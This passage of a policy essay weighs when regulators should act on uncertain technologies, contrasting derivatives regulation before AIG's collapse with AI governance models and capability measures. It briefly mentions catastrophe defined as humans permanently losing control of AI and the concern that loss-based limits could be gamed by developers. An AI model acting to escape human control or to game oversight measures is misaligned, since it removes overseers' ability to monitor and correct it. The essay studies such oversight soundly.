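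Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, making technologies less sensitive to error and managing how deeply they become entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than the remedies. They add that knowledge of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes before anyone understands the technology. For example, nobody in 1998 could have predicted the swaps on mortgage securities that AIG began selling five years later, but regulators knew that an insurer without reserves may be unable to pay its claims.

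### What waiting is worth

Economists call the benefit of postponing a hard-to-reverse decision its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out the idea in 1974 for choices such as building on wild land. Suppose a rule that nobody can repeal costs the economy 1 unit, and the technology has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. Imposing the rule now costs 1 for certain. If the regulator can wait until the danger is known, and a late rule works as well as an early one, the rule is needed only 2 percent of the time and its expected cost is 0.02. The option value of waiting is the difference, 0.98.

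That calculation assumes that a late rule works as well as an early one. If the danger would cause a loss of 100 and a late rule could prevent only half of it, waiting carries an expected loss of 1 (2 percent of 50), which cancels the saving. Permitting the technology is then also hard to reverse, so holding back has option value too. Robert Pindyck argued in 2000 that in environmental policy the sunk costs of a rule favor waiting, while lasting damage favors acting sooner, and the balance depends on their sizes.

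### Three choices, with numbers

A regulator usually has a third choice, which is to require information. Keep the possible loss at 100 and compare:

- **Waiting** costs nothing now. If the danger is real, late action saves half the loss.
- **Reporting** means that firms must tell the regulator what they are doing. It costs 0.2. Because the regulator sees trouble sooner and knows where it is, late action saves 80 percent of the loss.
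- **Full oversight now**, such as licensing, inspections and capital rules, costs 1 and prevents the loss.

If *p* is the chance that the technology is dangerous, the expected cost is 50*p* for waiting, 0.2 + 20*p* for reporting, and 1 for full oversight.

| Chance of danger | Waiting | Reporting | Full oversight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | **0.05** | 0.22 | 1 |
| 2 percent | 1 | **0.6** | 1 |
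| 10 percent | 5 | 2.2 | **1** |

Waiting is cheapest if the chance of danger is below about 0.7 percent, reporting is cheapest between 0.7 and 4 percent, and full oversight is cheapest above 4 percent. So the regulator only has to judge which of these three ranges the chance falls in, without estimating it precisely.

Uncertainty about the probability does not justify waiting either. Suppose a regulator is 90 percent sure that the chance of danger is 0.1 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent probability that the worriers are right and it is 10 percent. The weighted average is 1.09 percent. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.55 and reporting 0.42, so the regulator should require reports even if it thinks they will probably turn up nothing.

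The numbers are invented, and the answer moves when they do.

| What changes | Waiting is cheapest | Reporting is cheapest | Full oversight is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | below 0.7% | 0.7% to 4% | above 4% |
| The possible loss is 1,000 | below 0.07% | 0.07% to 0.4% | above 0.4% |
| Full oversight costs 5 | below 0.7% | 0.7% to 24% | above 24% |
| Full oversight prevents only 80 percent of the loss | below 0.7% | above 0.7% | never |
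| Reports do not improve late action | below 2% | never | above 2% |
| Late action saves 10 percent alone, 20 percent with reports | below 1.1% | never | above 1.1% |

The last three rows matter most. Early oversight is justified only if it works better than well-informed late action, and a 1999 capital rule based on credit ratings would probably have failed that test for AIG. Reporting is justified only if somebody reads the reports, believes them and can still act on them. In the last row, the technology is so entrenched that good information helps little, and the regulator should either act at once or leave the technology alone.

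If the reporting duty costs 0.6 or more, it is never the cheapest choice. Those who objected to the CFTC's questions in 1998 were in effect arguing that the questions cost too much, but a reporting duty that left the contracts' legal status alone would have avoided the problem they feared.

The option to repeal a rule also changes the answer. Suppose the cost of 1 is spread evenly over ten years and the regulator will know after three whether the danger is real. If it can then drop the rule, acting now costs only 0.3 when the technology proves harmless. Full oversight becomes the cheapest choice whenever the chance of danger is above 0.6 percent, and reporting is no longer the cheapest choice at any probability. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it is therefore easier to justify early than a permanent one.

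The example also leaves out the cost of late action, which hardly matters at these probabilities. It counts only average losses, though a society may reasonably pay more to avoid one loss of 100 than a hundred losses of 1. It assumes that the technology's benefits are the same under all three choices, apart from the stated costs.

To use the rule on a real technology, a regulator needs to estimate how likely and how large the harm is, how much of it late action could still prevent, how much more late action could prevent with reports, and what drawbacks each measure would have, including how hard it would be to undo. Most of these are unknown at the start, which is a reason to begin with rules that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument about AI. It notes that industries have called for more evidence to delay regulation before, and proposes 15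 goals for rules that would help governments identify and study the risks.

However, a mild measure is not always a safe compromise. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. If the law sets a low safety standard for the specialists alone, the builder can spend less on safety because the specialists must make up the shortfall. In one of the paper's numerical cases, two of three specialist products were less safe than with no rule at all. Suitable standards for both the builder and the specialists removed the problem. This result concerns minimum safety standards and does not carry over directly to a duty to report, which does not require specialists to make up for the builder's lower spending.

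### Learning from time or from use

The worked example assumes that the regulator will eventually learn whether the technology is dangerous. Economists who have modeled AI disagree about how that happens, and whether they recommend going slowly depends largely on which view they take.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, society grows more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that disaster strikes this year, times the chance that the sector is then stuck, times the value of everything it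 would lose afterwards.

Their illustration assumes that the technology has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, that such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and that half the sectors that adopt the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, only about 3 percent of sectors should have adopted it after 20 years, and full adoption takes about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

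In the model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and its future benefits are so large that a few years' delay loses little by comparison. This holds only when the damage is larger than the sector's output; otherwise, faster improvement speeds up adoption, as one would expect.

Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the harm. Taxes set sector by sector would correct this, but setting them requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A cruder policy also helps by letting low-risk sectors choose freely and keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until enough time has passed without harm.

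The argument so far assumes that knowledge arrives with time, however few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only through use, and that wider use makes this more likely. The model has two periods. Society chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first, sees whether harm appears, and chooses again in the second.

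An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Full adoption yields a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI proves harmful, damage of 10. A benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of one today. If society has no chance to learn whether AI is harmful, it should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 10 percent. Suppose instead that the chance of harm is 15 percent, but society can learn by using AI and withdraw it if harm appears. Adopting everywhere loses 0.5 on average in the first period. But in 85 percent of cases AI turns out to be safe, and the second period then brings a benefit worth 0.9, which adds 0.77 on average. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good should still try it.

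If society cannot withdraw AI after adopting it, the chance to learn from its use makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one bolder. At a 9 percent chance of harm, a planner who cannot learn would adopt AI fully, while one who can should stop at about 57 percent in the first period. At 11 percent, the planner who cannot learn would refuse AI altogether, while the one who can should adopt at about 44 percent. At 15 percent, both should refuse, because the information is no longer worth the risk of irreversible harm.

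Gans also considers the case in which laboratories can discover the harm without any public use. In that case there is never a reason to speed up adoption, and there can be a reason to delay it if it is irreversible. The dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore mostly a factual one about which harms testing can reveal. Gans expects tests to work for products such as drugs, but badly where people change their behavior in response to the technology. For instance, laboratory tests might show that AI makes school assessment harder, but not how students and teachers adjust over several years. Acemoglu and Lensman accept in their conclusion that people may learn things from early adoption that they would not learn from the passage of time alone.

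Both models treat a quiet year as good news, but the derivatives record gives reason to doubt that assumption. The swap market had many quiet years, but none of them tested it, as Greenspan acknowledged in 1998. A planner who grew more confident with each quiet year would have been most confident about AIG's swaps in 2006. Regulators learn very little from time or use about a danger that appears only in conditions that have not yet occurred. For dangers of this kind, they would do better to ask firms what would happen to them in a slump.

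### Speed limits and deadlines

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm and a regulator that both learn more about a technology as its scale grows and as time passes. The firm decides how far to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others or gains more than its share from success. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm knows or wants, and looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case.

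The answer is a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran it itself with only its own information, and forbids the firm to go faster. The firm may go slower, and if it does, it has probably seen something worrying. Because the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, a risk that deters the firm would be a bad bet for society too, so the regulator can leave that choice to the firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep to later.

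The cap is valuable because scaling up is irreversible, so holding back today preserves the option to stop later. The theorem does not determine how high the cap should be, and the regulator needs its own beliefs about the danger to set it. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not see this as very urgent for AI. Writing in June 2026, they judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But the absence of harm so far is weak evidence that the risk was small, for the same reason that AIG's good years were weak evidence that its risk was small.

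Delay can also be useful because people can use the time to make a technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) examines proposals to slow the development of frontier AI. These proposals tend to promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as permanently losing control of AI, and a deadline, so that the delay does not give the lead to a rival country. Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

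In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. The group estimates that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. The deadline allows 12 more months.

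The final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety and research is as productive as the forecasts imply, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no schedule can bring the danger down to the ceiling in time.

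Gan then looks for a plan that would work. The laboratory spends a year only on safety and then follows its original development path. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the forecasts imply. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

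The plan depends on lessons from early, weaker models still applying to later, stronger ones. If half of that knowledge fades along the way and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a one-year pause that shifts research computing to safety is about the ninth month, rather than the beginning. The analysis also assumes that the laboratory obeys, and it treats the rival only as a deadline. The 75 percent figure is far above the 5 to 10 percent that Gan reports as the median in surveys of AI researchers. A lower figure would not change the productivity thresholds, though, if the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion.

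For the worked example, Gan's result means that the share of the loss that late action prevents depends partly on what people do while they wait. A regulator who postpones a decision without paying for research, hiring staff or collecting reports gets only the benefit that comes from the passage of time.

### What happens while an agency waits

Economic models usually leave out politics and assume the regulator can act at any time. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American agencies cannot, and so they tend to postpone rules. Before issuing a rule, an agency must publish a proposal, answer public comments, show that the benefits justify the costs, and be ready to defend its reasoning in court. Each step requires information that does not exist for a new technology, and firms can make the task harder by flooding the agency with comments it has to answer.

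While an agency waits for evidence, it may lose the political strength to act on it. Start-ups that had no lobbyists hire them and form trade associations. They also take on workers, whose jobs become a reason to leave the industry alone. The public may grow attached to the technology too. Wansley asks the reader to imagine that mobile phones really did cause cancer. In the early 1990s, when few Americans had them, the government could probably have restricted their use. Today voters would resist even if the phone companies stayed silent.

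Wansley proposes letting agencies run controlled experiments with a risky new technology and restrict its use elsewhere until the experiments end. The agency would then have to write a rule or lift the restriction. Wansley accepts that the argument cannot be proved in the abstract and relies on examples, chiefly electronic cigarettes and hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas. Wansley excludes some risks because experiments may be impossible or unethical where the danger is catastrophic, and too slow where harm takes decades to appear.

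Derivatives fit only part of this account. The dealers were large banks from the start, so there was never an early period in which the industry lacked influence. An experiment with a few swaps would have revealed nothing about a crisis that arose from the size and concentration of the whole market. Wansley's point that inaction can entrench itself fits much better. By 1998 officials were defending the CFTC's hands-off policy by arguing that many contracts had come to depend on it.

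Because a technology can become entrenched, the case for action doesn't necessarily grow along with the evidence. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with an epidemic. Closing borders does the most good early, when officials know little about the disease. Once it has spread everywhere, they know much more, but closing borders achieves much less. In the worked example, the chance of danger may likewise rise while the share of the loss that late action can save falls, so a regulator could become certain that it should have acted only when it no longer has reason to act.

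### The case for permitting first

The opposite policy is to let people use a technology and correct the harms as they appear. Wansley, who opposes this policy, calls it the common law model, which lets the market innovate until evidence shows that a rule's benefits justify its costs.

Supporters of waiting can cite Gans, who notes that many studies already find that AI raises productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers, while most of the harms people fear may never appear. A ban or delay gives up real benefits to avoid possible losses. Precaution is also an unclear guide when a technology creates one risk and reduces another, as a driverless car might. Wansley concedes that early rules can become as hard to remove as the industries they govern, because statutes create interests that resist repeal.

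Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that measures applied after harm occurs, especially making firms pay for the damage they cause, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. A firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to use what it knows about its own product, and a regulator writing a rule in advance lacks that knowledge.

To show that regulation can discourage innovation, Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. But liability applies after harm occurs, and Gans recommends that kind of measure elsewhere. Firms respond to the prospect of paying damages as well as to the prospect of needing a license, so permitting a technology first does not avoid discouraging innovation.

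Liability also works only if the firm can pay, and AIG could not. When the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns, the threat of liability does little to make it careful. Gans's result depends on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits.

More careful versions of permitting first involve considerable preparation. Gans wants governments to invest early in ways to limit the damage, such as stronger cybersecurity and trusted records that AI forgeries could not corrupt, and to consider licensing private regulators who could react faster than an agency. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans calls for small-scale experiments while the harm can still be limited. Wansley also wants experiments but, unlike Gans, would make everyone outside them wait.

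Gans's argument is the stronger one for most uses of a new technology, where the damage is modest and someone can be made to repair it. It is weakest for rare and very large losses. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* makes much the same distinction. It recommends that governments normally revise their rules as they learn, but identify any extreme risks first and plan for those separately.

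## Measuring a technology while it is still small

A regulator who wants to act early has to distinguish a market that is becoming dangerous from one that is only growing. In 1998 the CFTC had to rely on a survey by the dealers' own trade group, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). Its members had reported interest-rate and currency contracts with a notional amount of $28.733 trillion in mid-1997, 154.2 percent more than at the end of 1994. To estimate the contracts' market value, the CFTC took 3 percent of that total, a ratio from a study by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), and got over $860 billion.

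A rise of 154.2 percent in two and a half years is about 45 percent a year, or a doubling every 22 months. The survey's other figures imply that growth was slowing, from 57 percent in 1995 to 44 percent in 1996 and then to a yearly rate of 27 percent in the first half of 1997. But the value of new contracts in that half-year was 46 percent higher than in the six months before, so the survey could support either alarm or calm.

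### Trillions or billions

The release's two totals differ by a factor of 33. Born used the notional amount to show that the market had outgrown the rules of 1993. Other regulators objected to treating it as a measure of danger. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets wrote in 1999 that it was "not a measure of the value or the riskiness" of a swap. The CFTC's own release carried a similar warning in a footnote.

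The objection was right for most swaps. The manufacturer's swap described earlier, on a $10 million loan, put about $410,000 at risk, or 4 percent of the notional amount. Firms that often trade with each other can also set gains against losses. The OCC calculated that this netting cut American banks' current exposures by over 63 percent in the third quarter of 1999. Ranking banks by notional amount could also mislead. Chase Manhattan Bank held $12.8 trillion of derivatives and Morgan Guaranty $9 trillion, but Morgan stood to lose $121 billion if its counterparties failed, against Chase's $106 billion.

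Market value is also a flawed measure, because it looks small in a quiet market. It is the cost of replacing contracts at today's prices, so a swap signed on fair terms starts with a market value of zero, which grows only after prices move. The 3 percent ratio also came from contracts on interest rates and currencies. In the earlier example of a credit default swap, the seller owed $6 million on a notional amount of $10 million, or 60 percent, so the full notional amount was a much better guide to what a seller owes after a default than 3 percent of it.

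The notional amount tracked growth and showed the most a CDS seller might owe, while market value showed who owed what that day. A regulator worried about a crisis needed to know what each firm would owe after a bad fall in prices. The OCC had a rough version of this for banks, because its exposure figures added an allowance for future price changes to the amounts currently owed. But those figures measured what banks could lose if their counterparties defaulted, and nobody published a similar figure for firms that sold protection.

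The most reassuring figure was the rate of past losses. In the third quarter of 1999, American banks wrote off $72 million on derivatives, or 0.02 percent of their exposure, compared with 0.43 percent on loans. By that measure, derivatives were about twenty times safer than lending. But regulators could not learn from that figure, or from the market's quiet years, how derivatives would perform in a slump.

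### The missing line

The Working Group's 1999 report put the world market at $80 trillion at the end of 1998. Interest-rate contracts made up 72 percent, currency contracts 26 percent, contracts on shares 2 percent and commodity contracts a fraction of a percent. The breakdown had no category for credit. The group took its categories from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and did not start collecting figures on credit default swaps until 2004.

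The omission occurred even though data were available. The OCC, one of four agencies that reviewed the Working Group's report and supported its conclusions, published quarterly figures on the credit derivatives held by American commercial banks. At the end of September 1999 these totaled $234 billion, of which Morgan Guaranty held $133 billion.

Even if credit derivatives had been reported on their own line, they would have looked negligible, at 0.7 percent of the banks' derivatives. Commodity derivatives were also a tiny share, but the Working Group did not ignore them because it knew that traders had cornered commodity markets before. Credit swaps needed the same kind of reasoning, based on how a contract could go wrong rather than how many contracts there were.

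Tracking growth within each category would also have helped. According to OCC (2001), the banks' credit derivatives had risen for eight straight quarters to reach $426 billion by the end of 2000. They had grown by 82 percent in fifteen months, while the banks' derivatives as a whole had grown by 14 percent. Congress passed the 2000 Act that December.

The OCC also reported that in September 1999 the banks had sold credit protection on $101 billion and bought it on $134 billion. Trades between two of these banks cancel out, so sellers outside the group had taken on a net $33 billion of credit risk. The OCC's report did not identify these sellers, which could have been foreign banks, securities firms or insurers.

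### A market that doubled every year

ISDA began surveying credit default swaps in 2001. GlobalCapital's *Outstanding Credit, FX, I-Rate Swaps Increases* gives a year-end total of $918.8 billion. DerivSource published ISDA's later results, including growth rates for 2005 and 2006, so the totals for 2004 and 2005 can be calculated from them.

| End of year | Credit default swaps, notional amount | Growth over the year |
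|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.92 trillion | |
| 2004 | about $8.4 trillion | |
| 2005 | about $17.1 trillion | 103 percent |
| 2006 | $34.5 trillion | 102 percent |
| 2007 | $62.2 trillion | 81 percent |

Over six years the market grew to almost 68 times its original size, doubling roughly every twelve months. If an agency needs three years to get from its first questions to a binding rule, a market growing at that rate will be eight times as large by the time the rule is in place. Doubling time is a poor measure of harm, but it does show how long an agency can wait before it starts.

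These totals call for some caution because only 76 of ISDA's 212 primary members supplied CDS figures for the middle of 2002, and other surveys produced different totals. For 2006, ISDA reported over $34 trillion and the British Bankers' Association just over $20 trillion, according to *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010), by Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff. The BIS counted $58 trillion at the end of 2007, a little less than ISDA.

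The notional amount can also fall while the danger stays the same. Orice Williams reported in *Systemic Risk* (2009), testimony for the GAO, that estimates of the notional amount had dropped from over $50 trillion in 2008 to about $28 trillion. Part of the drop came from trade compression, in which dealers cancel contracts that offset each other. A dealer that has both bought and sold protection on the same company can cancel both contracts and be no safer against that company's default than before.

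### Who had sold, on what, and with what collateral

No public series could answer those questions for the market as a whole. The OCC named banks but not the firms on the other side of their trades, and the BIS published totals. The British Bankers' Association split the market by product and by type of firm. The rating agency Fitch ran a survey that followed credit risk across sectors, the only one to do so according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *CDx Survey*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) later listed thin reporting and inadequate collateral among the market's weaknesses, and IMF staff noted that some of the problems had caused concern before the crisis.

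The breakdown by type of firm came closest to a warning. In 2000, commercial and investment banks bought 63 percent of protection and sold 81 percent. By 2006 they bought 59 percent and sold only 44 percent. In a $20 trillion market, that 15-point gap means banks had bought about $3 trillion more protection than they had sold. Hedge funds, which bought 28 percent and sold 32 percent, account for less than a third of this. The remaining $2 trillion or so came from a group that included insurers. Anyone with the survey could have worked this out in 2006, but the calculation would not have identified a particular company.

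A regulator looking for the largest firms would probably have missed AIG as well. Its $527 billion of credit default swaps made up less than 1 percent of the world total at the end of 2007, and the $78 billion on CDOs that caused most of its losses made up little more than a tenth of 1 percent. The big dealers had far larger books, but they bought swaps as well as selling them, while AIG bought few to offset those it sold. In May 2008, four months before AIG's rescue, BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the second half of 2007* (2008) described concentration in the derivatives market as "stable and low".

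Opacity can also be measured, roughly, by how far estimates of the same thing disagree. ISDA's growth figure implies a market of $11.3 trillion at the end of 1994. GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) gives $47.5 trillion for March 1995, more than four times as much, and warns that its figures for 1995 and 1998 are not directly comparable. Most of the gap between the ISDA and GAO estimates probably reflects how little ISDA's survey covered, but a legislator who asked in 1998 how large the market was could have got either answer.

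| Indicator | What people could see | Who, and when | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Swaps growing 45 percent a year; credit derivatives at US banks up 82 percent in 15 months | CFTC, 1998; OCC, 2001 | How fast swaps on mortgage debt were growing |
| Concentration | Nine banks with 94 percent of US bank derivatives; later, five with 92.9 percent | OCC, 1996; OCC, 2001 | Large sellers outside the banks |
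| Links between firms | Seven banks' exposure to counterparties at 272 percent of their capital | OCC, 1999 | Which counterparties, and who depended on them |
| Opacity | Market estimates four times apart; about a third of ISDA members answering on CDS | GAO, 1999; GlobalCapital, 2002 | What sellers would owe in a slump, and when collateral was due |

Most of the data in the middle two columns was public before Congress passed the 2000 Act. Only a regulator with the power to ask every large seller could have filled in the last column, and, as Williams testified, no American regulator had authority over all of them even in 2009. Britain's Financial Services Authority could collect information on most credit default swaps, and AIG's subsidiary traded from London, but this did not produce a public picture of who had sold what. A regulator with the legal power to collect data must also decide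 which data to collect.

### Counting the computing power behind an AI model

Lawmakers regulating AI have often started with an input, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) poses systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold ten times higher.

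Training compute has much the same advantages as the notional amount. Every developer can count it in the same unit and estimate it before the model exists, when a regulator still has time to ask questions. It also has the same weakness, since the amount of compute does not determine what the model can do.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable each year as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could then be matched in a little over three years by one that takes 10²⁵, and the new model would fall below a threshold that the old one exceeded. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this objection in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), saying that much of the recent speed-up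 in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. A compute threshold can still be a sensible trigger for reporting, as long as regulators revise it and do not treat models below it as safe.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR tried to measure the output directly. For eleven weeks from August 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

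Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate based mainly on an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated how capable Anthropic's models were, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is catching up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do.

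METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Public evidence supports the acceleration, if not its size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures in April. All of these numbers come from tasks whose answers can be scored, so they could overstate progress on open-ended work. They could also understate the danger if a model becomes able to do something harmful that nobody has written a test for.

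Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much more than the CFTC could get from swap dealers in 1998, but the company under study still decided which of its own data the public would see.

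In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less certain and called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. When measurements are this uncertain, a sharp cutoff at two lets a company choose the side it prefers. A safer rule would trigger extra scrutiny as soon as the upper end of the estimate reaches the cutoff.

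### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower value of either means better prediction.

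The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its models' loss on company code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model of late 2022, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose only from 37 to 47 percent. A large change in ability can therefore accompany a small change in loss, so a limit on loss would have to be set to the second or third decimal place.

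Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits have an advantage over a compute threshold because loss reflects improvements in training methods. OpenAI published its figures even though they help competitors judge its progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to collaborate. His main objection, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, which gives it much of its skill at science and programming. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1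 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, but a limit on loss would have treated them as equals because their losses are almost the same, about 0.904.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, and warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 supports the objection regardless. A workable limit would need a second measure, taken after all training is finished, and would have to apply when either measure reaches its threshold.

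The scores also cannot be compared between companies, because each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. A common test text would solve this if an outside evaluator kept it private and ran the test, since text that developers can see may end up in their training data. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the laboratories. OpenAI's essays do not mention outside checks, so under its proposal a regulator would still depend on what each developer chose to report, as the CFTC depended on ISDA's members in 1998.

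## Testing the reasons given for leaving it alone

A regulator that exempts a market usually writes down its reasons, and those reasons can stop being true. The CFTC attached conditions to its treatment of swaps in 1989 and 1993, and the President's Working Group gave Congress its reasons for a wider exclusion in 1999. Most of their claims about the market were accurate for interest-rate swaps at the time, but several were wrong about the credit default swaps that AIG began selling on mortgage debt four years later. No agency was responsible for rechecking them.

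### Conditions that could have raised an alarm

The CFTC left swaps alone only if they did not resemble futures contracts. The table lists the conditions as the CFTC described them in 1998, alongside what regulators knew about the market by the end of 1999.

| | 1989 statement | 1993 exemption | The market by 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Tailored to the two parties | Not an interchangeable contract with standard economic terms | Many swaps had similar terms |
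| Credit | Each side judges the other's credit | Creditworthiness is a material consideration | Still true, as long as nobody cleared swaps |
| Clearing | No clearing house or exchange-style margin | No clearing house that takes over the risk of default | The London Clearing House wanted to clear swaps |
| Trading | No exchange-style way of closing out a contract | No trading on a system where many parties can accept each other's offers | Firms were developing electronic systems |
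| Parties | Part of each side's business, with no marketing to the public | Listed institutions, and companies or people above set levels of wealth | New users with varying experience |

The CFTC wrote the 1993 conditions partly to keep an unregulated exchange from developing under the exemption. Swaps were exempt because they differed from exchange-traded contracts, so the case for exempting them would weaken if they stopped meeting any of the conditions. A regulator could have observed most of these changes, such as a rise in the share of new contracts that used the same terms. A rule could have required the CFTC to review the exemption once that share passed a set level.

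No such rule existed, and dealers had a strong legal reason to deny that anything had changed. A swap that broke a condition of its exemption lost that exemption and might be void. In October 1998 the Securities Industry Association (1998), which represented Wall Street firms, told the CFTC that it was "not aware of any standardization of swap transactions in the United States". It argued that dealers quoted prices for common maturities only as a way to find trading partners, and then negotiated every important term.

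Thirteen months later the Working Group proposed dropping the condition on standard terms because many swaps had similar main terms. It also proposed waiving the credit condition for cleared swaps and allowing electronic trading among parties dealing for their own account. It kept only one 1993 condition in full, the limit on who could take part. The group acknowledged that these changes would blur the line between swaps and futures.

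The proposal was sensible in itself, since standard contracts are easier to price and clear. But the old condition had supported one of the arguments for leaving swaps alone, and the group did not replace it. If Congress had kept the conditions and also adopted the group's clause protecting contracts that broke them, the CFTC could have used the conditions to trigger reviews without raising fears about existing contracts.

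Even so, these conditions would have missed AIG's swaps on mortgage debt. Large institutions negotiated them one by one, nobody cleared them, and the buyers watched AIG's credit rating closely. The swaps had become insurance, and the conditions tested only whether swaps were turning into futures.

### Users who could look after themselves

The CFTC's 1998 release would also have helped test the reasons for leaving over-the-counter derivatives alone. In it, the CFTC asked how products, users and dealers had changed since 1993, how much of the market was hedging and how much speculation, and whether traders could use swaps to manipulate commodity prices. The Working Group dealt with several of these points in two paragraphs. Its first reason was that sophisticated parties did not need the protections futures law gives small investors.

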